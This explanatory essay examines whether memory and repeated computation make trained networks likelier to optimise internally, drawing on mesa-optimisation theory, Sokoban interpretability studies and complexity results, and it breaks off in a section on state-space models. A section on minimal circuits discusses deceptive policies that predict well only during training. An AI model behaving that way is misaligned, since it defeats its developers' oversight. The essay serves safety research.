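# Do memory and repeated computation make trained models more likely to optimise internally?

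## What counts as optimisation inside a model, and what are state and iteration?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which measures the network's error on examples and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Training is therefore an optimisation process. The weights stay fixed afterwards, but the network can still run an optimisation process of its own while turning an input into an output. For example, a network that plays chess might work through possible continuations from a position and pick the best before giving its move. Gradient descent would have found weights that carry out this procedure, without anyone programming it.

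Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named this possibility mesa-optimisation, after the Greek for "below". It is also called learned optimisation or internal optimisation, and the training procedure is called the base optimiser. They also conjectured that a network is more likely to optimise internally if its architecture lets it save intermediate results and continue computing with them. This conjecture combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false: that such an architecture permits internal optimisation, that training finds it there, and that the memory or repetition is the reason. Finding a planner inside a network with memory is evidence for the first two claims, but it doesn't establish the third, because a network without memory might have learned to plan just as well.

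The question matters for safety because a model could optimise powerfully, without its developers intending it, for a criterion other than the one they trained it on. If memory and repeated computation make this more likely, developers could anticipate the risk, and perhaps reduce it, when they choose an architecture.

### The definition and its edges

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search itself; its designer did the searching. Their biological example is evolution, which shaped both plants and humans. Most plants carry out fixed responses that evolution selected, while humans also compare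 courses of action and choose among them.

The alternative to internal optimisation is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a situation to an output without comparing alternatives. A chess player with enough rules of thumb can play well without looking ahead. Asking what a system's behaviour appears to maximise does not help identify an optimiser, because every behaviour maximises something. For example, an observer could say that a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. An optimiser is distinguished by its inner objective, the criterion its internal process uses to rank candidates. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. The agent's inner objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training scores would be the same either way.

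Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, written in response to the 2019 work, maps the large middle ground between the bottle cap and the chess searcher. Selection means generating candidates, evaluating them and keeping the best. Control means steering along the single path actually taken, as a thermostat does. A guided missile may even contain a simple model of its target's motion and still compute its course by formula, without searching. The 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and Demski doubted that this was obviously the right choice, since a strong controller can pursue a target effectively without comparing options. A commenter on the essay added that a system can also search inside a mistaken model of the world and optimise nothing outside it. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a system searches internally.

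It is also not always clear whether a model has an explicit objective. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness, and a trained network could well be messy, with its criterion spread across many partial rules. Hubinger and colleagues themselves conceded that there is no general, precise definition of an optimiser. The idea has nonetheless entered ordinary teaching. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents internal optimisation as something that can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including a next-word predictor.

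### Searching over plans, and fitting a small model

The experimental evidence concerns two rather different processes, one of which is search over plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was model-free, so its designers gave it no explicit model of how the puzzle responds to moves. The paper counts such an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. This definition is slightly weaker than the 2019 one, because an agent that discards routes which run into walls is evaluating plans, though it may have no single objective on which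 it scores them all.

The other process is fitting a small model to the input. It is one possible explanation of in-context learning, in which a network improves at a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Transformers are the architecture behind most language models. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that they fit the small model by gradient descent, and that this model exists only in their activations, the temporary values a network computes for a given input.

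A toy case shows what that would involve. Let the input contain two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by the query 3. The internal model is a single number *w*, which predicts *w* times the input, and the criterion is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(*w*) = ½(2 − *w*)² + ½(4 − 2*w*)²

At *w* = 0 the slope of L is −10, so a gradient step of size 0.1 moves *w* to 1 and the prediction for the query to 3. A second step gives *w* = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, and a third gives 1.75 and 5.25. Each step halves the distance to the right answer, 6. A layer of attention (the part of a transformer that lets each position in the input gather information from other positions) can take the first of these steps without computing *w* itself. For each example it multiplies the error by the example's input and by the query, then it adds up the results and multiplies by the step size: 0.1 × (2×1×3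 + 4×2×3) = 3. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified, linear kind of attention can do this for models that predict the next item of a sequence, and they reported signs of a related but more complicated procedure in the layers of trained transformers. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) dispute the finding in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, where they reject the view that trained transformers solve such problems by implementing a standard regression method.

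Even if the mechanism is real, it may not count as search. In an earlier paper, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". In the online thread *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, davidad called the result strong evidence that mesa-optimisers exist in practice. Another participant, nostalgebraist, replied that a program that can take the derivative of any function differs from one that computes a single function that happens to be a derivative. The transformers are the second kind. In the toy case, "error times input" is the slope of the squared error and of nothing else. The layer would need a different computation to minimise the absolute error, because it has no separate objective that one could swap out. And if a fixed formula is enough to make something an optimiser,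 then every program is one, since for any program one can find a function that its output maximises.

In the Alignment Forum copy of the thread, a defender of the label pointed out that a criterion requiring power-seeking would exclude even gradient descent, which everyone agrees is an optimisation algorithm. The original poster thought it sensible to require a retargetable process, but wondered whether a circuit that could switch among three error measures would qualify, and suspected that there is no sharp cutoff. People also use the word "search" differently. A commenter in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* would not normally apply it to a program that updates its estimates of how much several slot machines pay, whereas a participant in *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* treats search and optimisation as near synonyms.

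Under a literal reading of the 2019 definition, nostalgebraist seems to be right, because the layer applies a learned update rule without evaluating an objective or comparing values of *w*. The objection is stronger still if, as some argue, one can rewrite any update of stored state as a gradient step on some function. But it matters less for the question about memory and repetition. Model fitting still takes several steps, each using the result of the previous one, and it needs somewhere to store the partial result, so it is a fair test of whether an architecture encourages procedures of this kind. It is reasonable to call model fitting internal optimisation in a broad sense, as long as nobody treats a network that fits regression lines as evidence for networks that plan.

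### Where state and iteration can live

State is information that a model computes at one step and can read at a later one. Iteration means applying a computation repeatedly to its own result. A model can have state and iteration in several places, and the proportion of each varies by architecture.

| Place | What carries the state | What repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Across time steps, in a recurrent network | Activations from the previous step | The network, once per new observation, or several times if it has internal repetitions ("ticks") |
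| In repeated layers, as in a looped transformer | Activations from the previous round | One block of layers, several times before any output |
| In the attention context of an ordinary transformer | Activations at earlier positions in the input | Nothing within a single pass; each layer runs once |
| In written text, as in a chain of thought | The words that the model has already written | The whole model, once per new word or piece of a word |
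| In external memory, as in a neural Turing machine | Entries in a separate store that the network writes and reads | The network, once per time step |

A model can have state with very little iteration. If a network records that it passed a red door and looks the fact up a hundred steps later, it has used memory but has not refined anything. A model can also iterate without lasting memory. A looped transformer may run its block ten times on one input and then start afresh on the next, so its state lasts only from one round to the next. A feedforward network also performs many operations in sequence, but it computes its output in one pass through a fixed number of layers and keeps nothing between inputs. One can always unroll a loop of known length into a stack of layers, and the post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* uses this to explain how a transformer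 could run gradient descent at all. But the layers of an ordinary stack have separate weights, so training has to find the repeated operation again in each layer, and the number of steps is fixed.

Suppose each layer of a network marks every open square in a maze that is next to an already marked square. At first, only the agent's own square is marked, and the goal is twelve squares away along the corridors. A network with four layers spreads the marks four squares in one pass. If it discards its activations after each pass, every pass starts again from the agent's square and gets no further than four squares. If it carries the marks forward, they reach eight squares on the second pass and the goal on the third.

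A twelve-layer feedforward network can find a goal up to twelve squares away in a single pass, without state or iteration. A four-layer block can do the same by looping three times before the agent moves. If the goal is sixteen squares away, the twelve-layer network fails, while the loop needs only one more round. State alone doesn't guarantee a longer search. A four-layer network that remembered which squares the agent had visited, but not the marks, could still search only four squares ahead.

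The marks alone are not optimisation either, since they only show which squares the agent can reach. The process becomes a search over routes, in roughly the 2019 sense, if the marks also record distance, the shorter route is kept wherever two meet, and the agent follows the route that remains. An agent can also get out of many mazes without any marks by keeping one hand on the wall. Trained networks can do something similar to the marking process. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes learned filters in a recurrent Sokoban player that extend a stored plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network runs three layers three times for each move, which gives it nine layers of sequential computation before it acts.

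### Three kinds of evidence

In the maze, an agent that must move after every pass makes its first two moves before the marks have arrived. If it can wait for two passes while the maze stays unchanged, it will know the way. Researchers give real agents a similar delay by adding thinking steps, which are extra computation with no new information. The design that Taufeeque and colleagues examined solves 4.7% more Sokoban levels if it receives the first observation ten times before acting. Some agents also create the delay themselves. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) observed their agent pacing in cycles at the start of a level and showed that training rewards this behaviour. Such gains show that the network can use extra computation, but not that the computation is a search, since complex heuristics might produce the same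 improvement, as Bush and colleagues point out. The absence of a gain does not rule out search either, because the network may have finished its search within the normal time.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. Because a probe might instead compute the answer from what is visible on the board, Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the raw observation. The probes trained on the agent's activations did far better, which is good evidence that the information is present in the network. This does not show that the network uses the information or how the network produced it. For example, an agent could represent its next ten moves because a rule of thumb generated them.

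To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) erased the carried-over values in the 59 channels that appeared to hold the plan, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels and by 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen plan channels, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. This shows that the agent relies on its stored plan, but not that it chose the plan by comparing it with others. Showing that would require following the plan as it forms and observing the network replace a worse route with a better one. No study of a single network can show that memory or repetition caused it to plan, because that requires a comparison with networks that lack the feature but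 are trained on the same task and given as many sequential steps.

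## Why would storing state and iterating favour optimisation?

Hubinger and colleagues argue for a link between memory and internal optimisation in a single paragraph of their 2019 paper. They call the relevant feature statefulness and list it among several features of a training set-up that could make internal optimisation more likely. They offer theoretical reasons but no experiments, because they expected internal optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

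### The argument step by step

Optimisation takes many steps, and many of them can't start until earlier ones have finished. A heuristic can get from situation to answer in far fewer steps.

A model without state has to complete all of its steps before it answers. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on time complexity, the number of steps that a procedure needs. The training objective has no term for time. The penalty arises because a procedure that needs more steps than the network has layers never reaches an answer, so training doesn't reward it, however good the answer would have been.

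A recurrent network can store intermediate results and use them to continue a computation it had not finished by its last output. Hubinger and colleagues also imagined a network that keeps state from one episode to the next (an episode is one complete run of a task, such as a single game), which could let it learn over longer periods. They called such an architecture completely hypothetical at the time.

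Training and the trained model can be seen as sharing the work of finding good actions. Training tunes heuristics in advance that have to serve in every situation, while an internal optimiser finds an action at run time for the situation it faces. On this view, giving the model more time allows more of the work to be done at run time, which favours internal optimisation.

The 2019 paragraph discusses memory and does not treat iteration as a separate factor. But its argument also applies to iteration, because a looped transformer relaxes the same limit on computation by running more rounds before it answers. The argument is only that state favours optimisation, other things being equal, so a stateful model may still never optimise and a stateless one may.

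### A toy model of the division of labour

Extra time at run time makes no difference unless training rewards using it. Hubinger and colleagues address this with a toy model in which they measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

Suppose that a task comes in *N* different instances, each of which calls for a completely different policy, or rule for choosing actions. Three other quantities matter:

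- *P* is the optimisation that the base optimiser applies in total, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the optimisation that the trained network applies at run time to the instance in front of it.
- *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that training must spend to produce a network capable of *x* bits of run-time optimisation.

The remainder, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning the policy directly, and training has to spread it over all *N* instances. The network can apply the whole of *x* to a single instance. Each instance therefore receives a total of

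(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

and the toy model assumes that training arrives at the value of *x* that makes this total largest, as long as *f*(*x*) does not exceed *P*.

For example, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*², so that each extra bit of run-time optimisation takes more training effort than the last. With 100 instances, the best choice is *x* = 50. Building that capability takes 2,500 bits, and the other 7,500 go into heuristics, which provide 75 bits for each instance. The total is 125 bits per instance, compared with 100 without run-time optimisation. Training stops at 50 because the next bit would take 101 bits of training effort, which would provide slightly more than one bit per instance if put into heuristics. With only four instances, the best choice is *x* = 2, and the total of 2,501 barely improves on the 2,500 that heuristics alone provide.

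In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues add that *x* must have some maximum, because a trained network has access to only so much computation. They do not connect this maximum with state. Reading state and iteration as things that raise the maximum is an extension of their model, but it fits the argument about deadlines closely. Suppose that a network without state can manage at most ten bits before it has to answer:

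| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* with no cap | Total with no cap | Total if *x* is at most 10 | Total with heuristics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2,501 | 2,501 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 10 | 505 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 109 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 19.9 | 10 |

With these numbers, the cap matters only above 20 instances. It removes 16 bits at 100 instances and about four fifths of the total at 1,000. State therefore helps only if the task is diverse enough for the network to reach the cap. The paper's example of a task at the other extreme is tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with simple rules, so training would not favour an optimiser even if the network had memory.

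The effect of extra steps on the cap depends on the procedure. A procedure that discards half of the remaining candidates at every step gains one bit per step, so ten times as many steps give ten times as many bits. Blindly checking candidates one at a time takes about a thousand checks to gain ten bits, and ten times as many checks add only about 3.3 more. A network that had learned only this second procedure would gain much less from memory.

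### Doubts about the toy model

Hubinger and colleagues call several of the toy model's assumptions questionable. One is that the cost *f*(*x*) does not depend on the number of instances, which they justified by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, called this assumption blatantly false for any realistic optimiser, because practical search relies on knowledge of the domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop, but hard in general. One co-author conceded that the cost would vary somewhat, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimisation they require. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and the exchange ended there.

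The worked example's result depends heavily on how the cost changes with the number of instances. Suppose the cost rises in proportion to that number, so that *f*(*x*) = *Nx*²/100. This matches the original cost at *N* = 100, but the best *x* is now 50 for four instances as well as for a hundred, and it stays at 50 until the training budget runs out at 400 instances. Diversity therefore no longer pushes training towards run-time optimisation. The cap still matters, but for a reason unrelated to diversity.

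Another commenter questioned whether more tasks means a larger *N*. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, did well across many tasks with a single policy, predicting the next piece of text. If one policy serves many instances, they hardly count as separate instances in the toy model, and heuristics remain practical. Whether a task is diverse in the relevant sense therefore depends on whether a solution to one instance helps with the next, not only on the number of instances.

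### Room for an algorithm, and a short description of it

Statefulness also overlaps with what Hubinger and colleagues call model capacity, the range of algorithms that training could find in a given architecture. A wider range is more likely to include an optimiser, and they name recurrent networks and neural Turing machines as architectures with a wide range. The forum version uses the term "algorithmic range" instead, and an exchange below it shows how this differs from capacity in the ordinary sense. A lookup table with billions of rows has a lot of ordinary capacity because it can store an enormous number of answers, but it has almost no algorithmic range because it can only look them up. State widens the range by making longer procedures possible.

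Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and an optimiser can be a compact way of storing a complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has to output the route through one long maze. A general method for finding paths takes less space to write down than a list of every turn. If the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, training might produce a method that solves all mazes, even though the network was trained on only one.

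According to the paper, one source of this pressure is weight sharing, which means using the same weights in several places. Adding layers to an ordinary network provides more steps but also more weights in which to store heuristics, whereas running the same block again adds only steps. The extra computation then has to reuse a procedure the network already has, which favours procedures whose results improve with repetition. Search is one such procedure, but a network can also refine a guess repeatedly by fixed rules, without comparing alternatives.

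*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the argument from compactness. With unlimited computation, a short program that searches for a policy can replace the policy. With a fixed budget, the search uses computation and memory that could have gone into running a better policy, and the essay argues that gradient descent does not favour short programs strongly enough to offset this. The objection applies particularly to ordinary networks, where training sets each weight separately. It is weaker for looped networks, whose designers already impose a short description by using the same weights in every round. The essay's conclusion covers only search, not other forms of internal optimisation, so it leaves open whether a network would learn to fit a small model to its input.

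### Would the extra steps go into search?

An architecture that can hold a better optimiser can usually hold better heuristics too, since a learned rule can also use remembered facts. If adding state improves both, it favours optimisation only when optimisers improve more, and the 2019 paragraph doesn't establish that they do.

Chess, Go and shogi were the paper's main examples of games in which heuristics alone do not scale. In 2019, the best programs for these games combined a trained network with a hand-written search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an agent without that procedure would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well. The commenter who had objected to the cost assumption disagreed here too, and predicted that a large enough bundle of learned heuristics would suffice. AlphaZero, the leading program of this type, would still play very well without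 its search. One of the authors put its strength without search at about International Master level, well short of superhuman, and suspected that the network was already doing some search internally. The commenter also pointed to the agents that played the video games Dota and StarCraft without any built-in search, but allowed that they might contain hidden optimisers.

Under Hubinger and colleagues' forum post, the commenter also claimed that heuristics are enough for any level of performance. Another participant offered a game as a counterexample. The game starts with an empty string of text. Two players take turns adding an A or a B, and after each turn a scrambling function called SHA256 replaces the string with one that has no visible relation to it. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first binary digit of the result is 1. No heuristic can tell a good position from a bad one,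 so a player has to follow the possible continuations to the end. Because the starting point never changes, a network could in principle memorise the right move for all 1,023 positions in which a player has to choose. A one-player version starts from a random string, so memorising the moves would require an astronomically large table.

The commenter accepted the example but restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, a term the commenter had no definition for. The hash game shows that heuristics can't replace search in every task. But a task may have to be very unusual before heuristics fail completely, since the game's inventor had to remove every regularity that a network could learn. Puzzles such as Sokoban are in between, with many regularities and some positions that require a long calculation, so only experiments can show which kind of solution training finds.

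To search well, a network must not only store state but also know which options are available, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. A hand-written chess search can use the exact rules of the game, whereas a learned search has to rely on a learned model of its environment. Errors in that model can accumulate as the plan gets longer, so past some point more steps would only compound them.

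In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless gives a reason to expect delegation. He argues that gradient descent is simple and inefficient, so a system capable of sophisticated learning would have to contain a better learning procedure of its own. He put the chance of this at about 70% if AI of roughly human generality arrives within two decades through essentially current techniques. His argument is about learning rather than planning, and it supports the idea that training delegates work in any architecture where a model can learn from what it observes at run time, not specifically in recurrent networks.

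The choice between heuristics and search may also be less sharp than the argument implies. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that internal optimisation will be a messy mixture of the two, spread across the network, and that current transformers and image-processing networks can probably already do some internal optimisation. If so, state would shift the mixture gradually, and there would probably be no clear threshold at which a network becomes an optimiser.

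### Can a model reread its history instead?

A recurrent network's state comes entirely from its weights and inputs. A large enough transformer that sees the whole history of a task could therefore recompute anything the recurrent network carries forward. For example, a recurrent network might keep a running estimate of how often each of several slot machines pays out, while a transformer could recount the wins and losses before each choice. If so, the lack of recurrence should make little difference to whether a transformer learns to optimise internally.

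Secrets seem to be an exception, but here recurrence helps only by supplying missing information, which the input could supply instead. Suppose a model must pick a random number, announce a scrambled version of it and later reveal the number. A recurrent network can keep the number in its state. A model that sees only the announcement would have to undo the scrambling, which may be practically impossible. If its input also includes the random digits behind the choice, however, it can reread them and make the same choice again.

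The objection is convincing for memory of facts but weaker for unfinished computation. A recurrent network that has worked on a plan for fifty time steps can continue from where it stopped. A model that starts again from the history has to repeat the whole chain of steps before its next answer, and its fixed number of layers limits how long a chain it can compute in one pass. The statefulness argument therefore depends much more on saving sequential steps than on remembering observations. A recurrent network also learns what to write into its own state, while a model that only reads a history can influence that history only through its own earlier outputs.

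### An optimiser that training can't reach

Training may not find an optimiser even if one fits the architecture and would score better than any heuristic. Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to lower the error at least approximately. Hubinger and colleagues call an algorithm reachable if a path of such improvements leads to it. They argue that optimisers could be hard to reach because much of the machinery may have to be in place before any of it improves performance. For example, a network that can generate plans gains nothing from them until it can also evaluate them.

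Iteration could help here, because any improvement to a looped block takes effect in every round, while an ordinary stack has to learn the operation separately in each layer. Some searches are also useful before they are fully learned. A maze-solving network that has learned to spread its marks by one square can already find adjacent goals, and each further square brings more goals within range, so gradient descent can improve the search gradually. This is less true of chess, where looking one move ahead without considering the reply can be worse than following a good rule of thumb.

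Recurrence can also make training harder. Gradient descent adjusts an early step by tracing its effect on the error back through every later step, and over long sequences the gradient often shrinks towards zero or grows uncontrollably. Training may then find fewer algorithms even though the added state lets the architecture express more. A proof that a recurrent network could implement some search is therefore weak evidence that a trained one does.

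### Penalties on time, and the smallest circuits

Hubinger and colleagues reasoned that if a loose time limit favours internal optimisation, a tight one should discourage it. They expected a penalty on running time to push training towards working out heuristics in advance, and a penalty on description length to favour optimisers. They also proposed an extreme version, which they labelled speculative, that no Boolean circuit that solves a problem with the smallest possible size or depth is an internal optimiser. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Intuitively, a search uses gates on candidates that it later rejects, and a smaller circuit would leave those gates out.

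The conjecture goes back to a worry in Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018). Selecting an algorithm for predicting well might produce what he called a daemon, an algorithm that predicts well only because doing so serves its own goals, and that may stop predicting well when conditions change. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuits are free of daemons. There was some reason to hope so, because an algorithm that behaves well only during training needs extra steps to check whether training is over, and pressure for speed would remove those steps.

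Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive under two assumptions. The first is that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by learning a policy for each task and then running it. The second is that this learning produces a deceptive policy on at least one of the tasks. These tasks can be combined into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The score on the combined task is the average score over the separate tasks, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. That circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever the task drawn is one on which learning produces such a policy. The pressure for a small circuit applies to the learner but not to the policies it selects.

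A commenter objected that the smallest circuit would contain the right policies and skip the learning. Hubinger replied that stored policies take up more space with every added task, whereas a learner's size is fixed. If each stored policy took 50 gates and a learner took 10,000, the learner would be smaller for any set of more than 200 tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, for which he doubted that anything could beat a procedure like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a plain lookup table would not be the answer, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster than learning. Another commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches. It proves that a problem about sets of tasks is equivalent to a problem about single tasks, and it remains open whether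 any realistic set satisfies the assumptions.

The result concerns deception, so it does not directly refute the conjecture about internal optimisers, but the assumption behind it does. If learning at run time takes less computation than any other way of handling some set of tasks, then the smallest circuit for that set contains an optimiser, in the broad sense that includes model fitting, even though the circuit has no recurrent state or loops. A time penalty alone would then not keep optimisation out of a stateless network if the tasks were diverse enough. The toy model also predicts this when *N* is large. Practical training does not find the smallest circuit, so these arguments show the limits of what a time penalty could guarantee but do not predict what a particular network will learn.

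### What the argument predicts

If the statefulness argument is right, experiments should show several things:

- On varied tasks that require long chains of dependent steps, networks with state or repeated layers should optimise internally more often than comparable networks that have to answer sooner. On narrow tasks the difference should be small or absent.
- Extra thinking steps should help most on the instances that require the longest plans, and researchers should be able to observe the network improving a stored plan during those steps.
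- A feedforward network with enough layers should be able to learn the same kind of procedure. If it does so just as readily, sequential steps were what mattered. If recurrent or looped networks still optimise more at equal depth, shared weights or lasting memory must contribute something of their own.
- Additional steps without additional weights should favour optimisation, while additional weights without additional steps should favour heuristics.
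- A training penalty on the number of steps should push a network back towards heuristics, even if its architecture permits a long search.

Either of two results on a varied task with long dependencies would be the clearest evidence against the argument. In the first, stateful networks have ample time and train successfully but still rely on heuristics. In the second, stateless networks of equal depth learn to search as often as stateful ones.

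## How many steps can each architecture take before it must answer?

The statefulness argument relies on a limit on networks without state, which must finish every step of a procedure before they answer. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, shows how strict this limit is for particular architectures. The results do not divide architectures simply by whether they have memory.

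This section counts steps by serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a machine that can do several at once needs only three rounds. It adds four pairs, then two pairs of sums, then the last two sums. The serial depth is three for eight numbers and ten for 1,024. Widening a network lengthens the chain very little, because most of the added operations run side by side.

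Some tasks need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. Suppose five balls lie under five cups and someone reads out a long list of swaps. Instead of following the swaps one at a time, we can combine neighbouring pairs into single rearrangements without knowing where the balls are. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one, again in three rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list. No known method of reasonable size handles lists of every length in the same number of rounds, and most complexity theorists think none exists.

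### What a single pass rules out

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, but only as fast as a polynomial, such as its square or cube. Each gate can count how many of its inputs are on and compare the count with a threshold.

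The proof's main assumption is that precision is limited. If the input has *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), each value inside the transformer may use a number of bits proportional to log *n*, which is enough to identify any position in the input. Real transformers use a fixed number of bits, which is a stricter limit. The proof also assumes that the feedforward part of each layer needs little memory to compute.

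The theorem excludes some tasks that matter for optimisation. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and AI planning in its general form. Most of these exclusions depend on unproven conjectures. The exclusion of linear equations assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The exclusion of the cups task assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of problems circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Almost all specialists accept both conjectures, but nobody has proved that even one problem in P lies outside TC⁰.

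The theorem also applies only to exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may handle short inputs perfectly, or give good approximate answers to long ones, without contradicting it. The theorem no longer applies once a model can read its own earlier output.

### Writing the steps down

In a chain of thought, each token that the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can continue from the result of the last. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the benefit depends on how fast the number of written steps grows with the input length *n*:

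- With about log *n* steps, a transformer gains little. It can still solve only problems that need very little working memory, and the paper found no concrete problem for which so few steps would help.
- With a number of steps proportional to *n*, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Tracking the cups is a task of this kind.
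- With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

The proofs have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at a given place on the tape, so *t* tokens are enough to simulate *t* steps. With no limit on length, a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes in its overview of the field. It could therefore carry out any search procedure that a programmer could write.

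These positive results assume an idealised transformer. Each attention head divides its attention equally among the best-matching positions and ignores all others, a position cannot attend to itself, and a layer can normalise a selected part of its input. Numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the written steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) uses much the same model. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) analyses transformers with constant precision and reports experiments on four arithmetic problems. On the three that were inherently serial, transformers succeeded only with a chain of thought.

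In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a model decides whether a route exists through a network of one-way links by writing out a number of steps proportional to *n*², where *n* is the length of the network's description in tokens. For a description of 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million passes through the model.

### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer gains depth by repeating layers, without writing intermediate tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, for an input of length *n*, about log *n* repetitions are enough to simulate any finite-state machine or decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected. If the usual conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do either task for every input length.

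The earlier maze example shows how so few rounds can be enough. Its marks spread one square per layer, so a goal twelve squares away needed twelve layers. A network could instead keep, for every square, a list of all the squares within a certain distance. If A can reach B in four moves and B can reach C in four, then A can reach C in eight, so each round of combining lists doubles the distance. Starting from lists of immediate neighbours, four rounds reach squares up to sixteen moves away. This requires a wider network, because a maze of 100 squares now needs up to 10,000 entries instead of 100 marks. The twelve-layer limit applied only to the method of spreading marks, and the statefulness argument is weaker wherever a network can find a shortcut like this.

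The theorem makes similar idealising assumptions about attention, normalisation and precision. The weights must be the same for every input length. A transformer layer adds its output to a running total, so the construction also has to clear leftover results from each round to keep them from corrupting the next. A looped network that learned such a procedure would have to learn to clear them too.

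Unrolling a loop into separate layers lets an ordinary transformer do the same work on inputs up to a certain size. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to simulate a finite-state machine on strings of up to 107 symbols, and to solve connectivity for networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. Some setting of the weights could reach these limits, but existing 80-layer models may not. Even so, a theorem about unlimited lengths may rule out very little at the lengths a model actually receives.

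Looping is also an efficient way to get this ability. Under the same conjectures, a chain of thought would need more than logarithmically many steps to recognise the hardest of these strings, and a fixed-depth network would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial. A loop has an advantage over a chain of thought because each round revises the activations at every position, while each written step adds only one token.

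### Recurrent in name only

State-space models process a sequence by updating a stored state at every token, as recurrent networks do. S4 and Mamba are the best-known examples. They might seem to have a chain of steps as long as the text, but their updates are linear. If *xᵢ* is the input at step *i*, the new state is

*hᵢ* = *Aᵢhᵢ₋₁* + *Bᵢxᵢ*

where the matrices *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* determine how much of the old state to keep and how to add the input. Starting from an empty state, the third state works out as

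*h₃* = *A₃A₂B₁x₁* + *A₃B₂x₂* + *B₃x₃*

Neither *h₁* nor *h₂* appears on the right-hand side. Suppose that *A* is always ½, *B* is always 1 and the inputs are 4, 2 and 6. Updating step by step gives the states 4, 4 and 8. The direct formula gives the third state as ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 + 6, which is also 8. A computer can calculate the three terms at the same time and add them in a tree, so it doesn't have to compute the states one after another.

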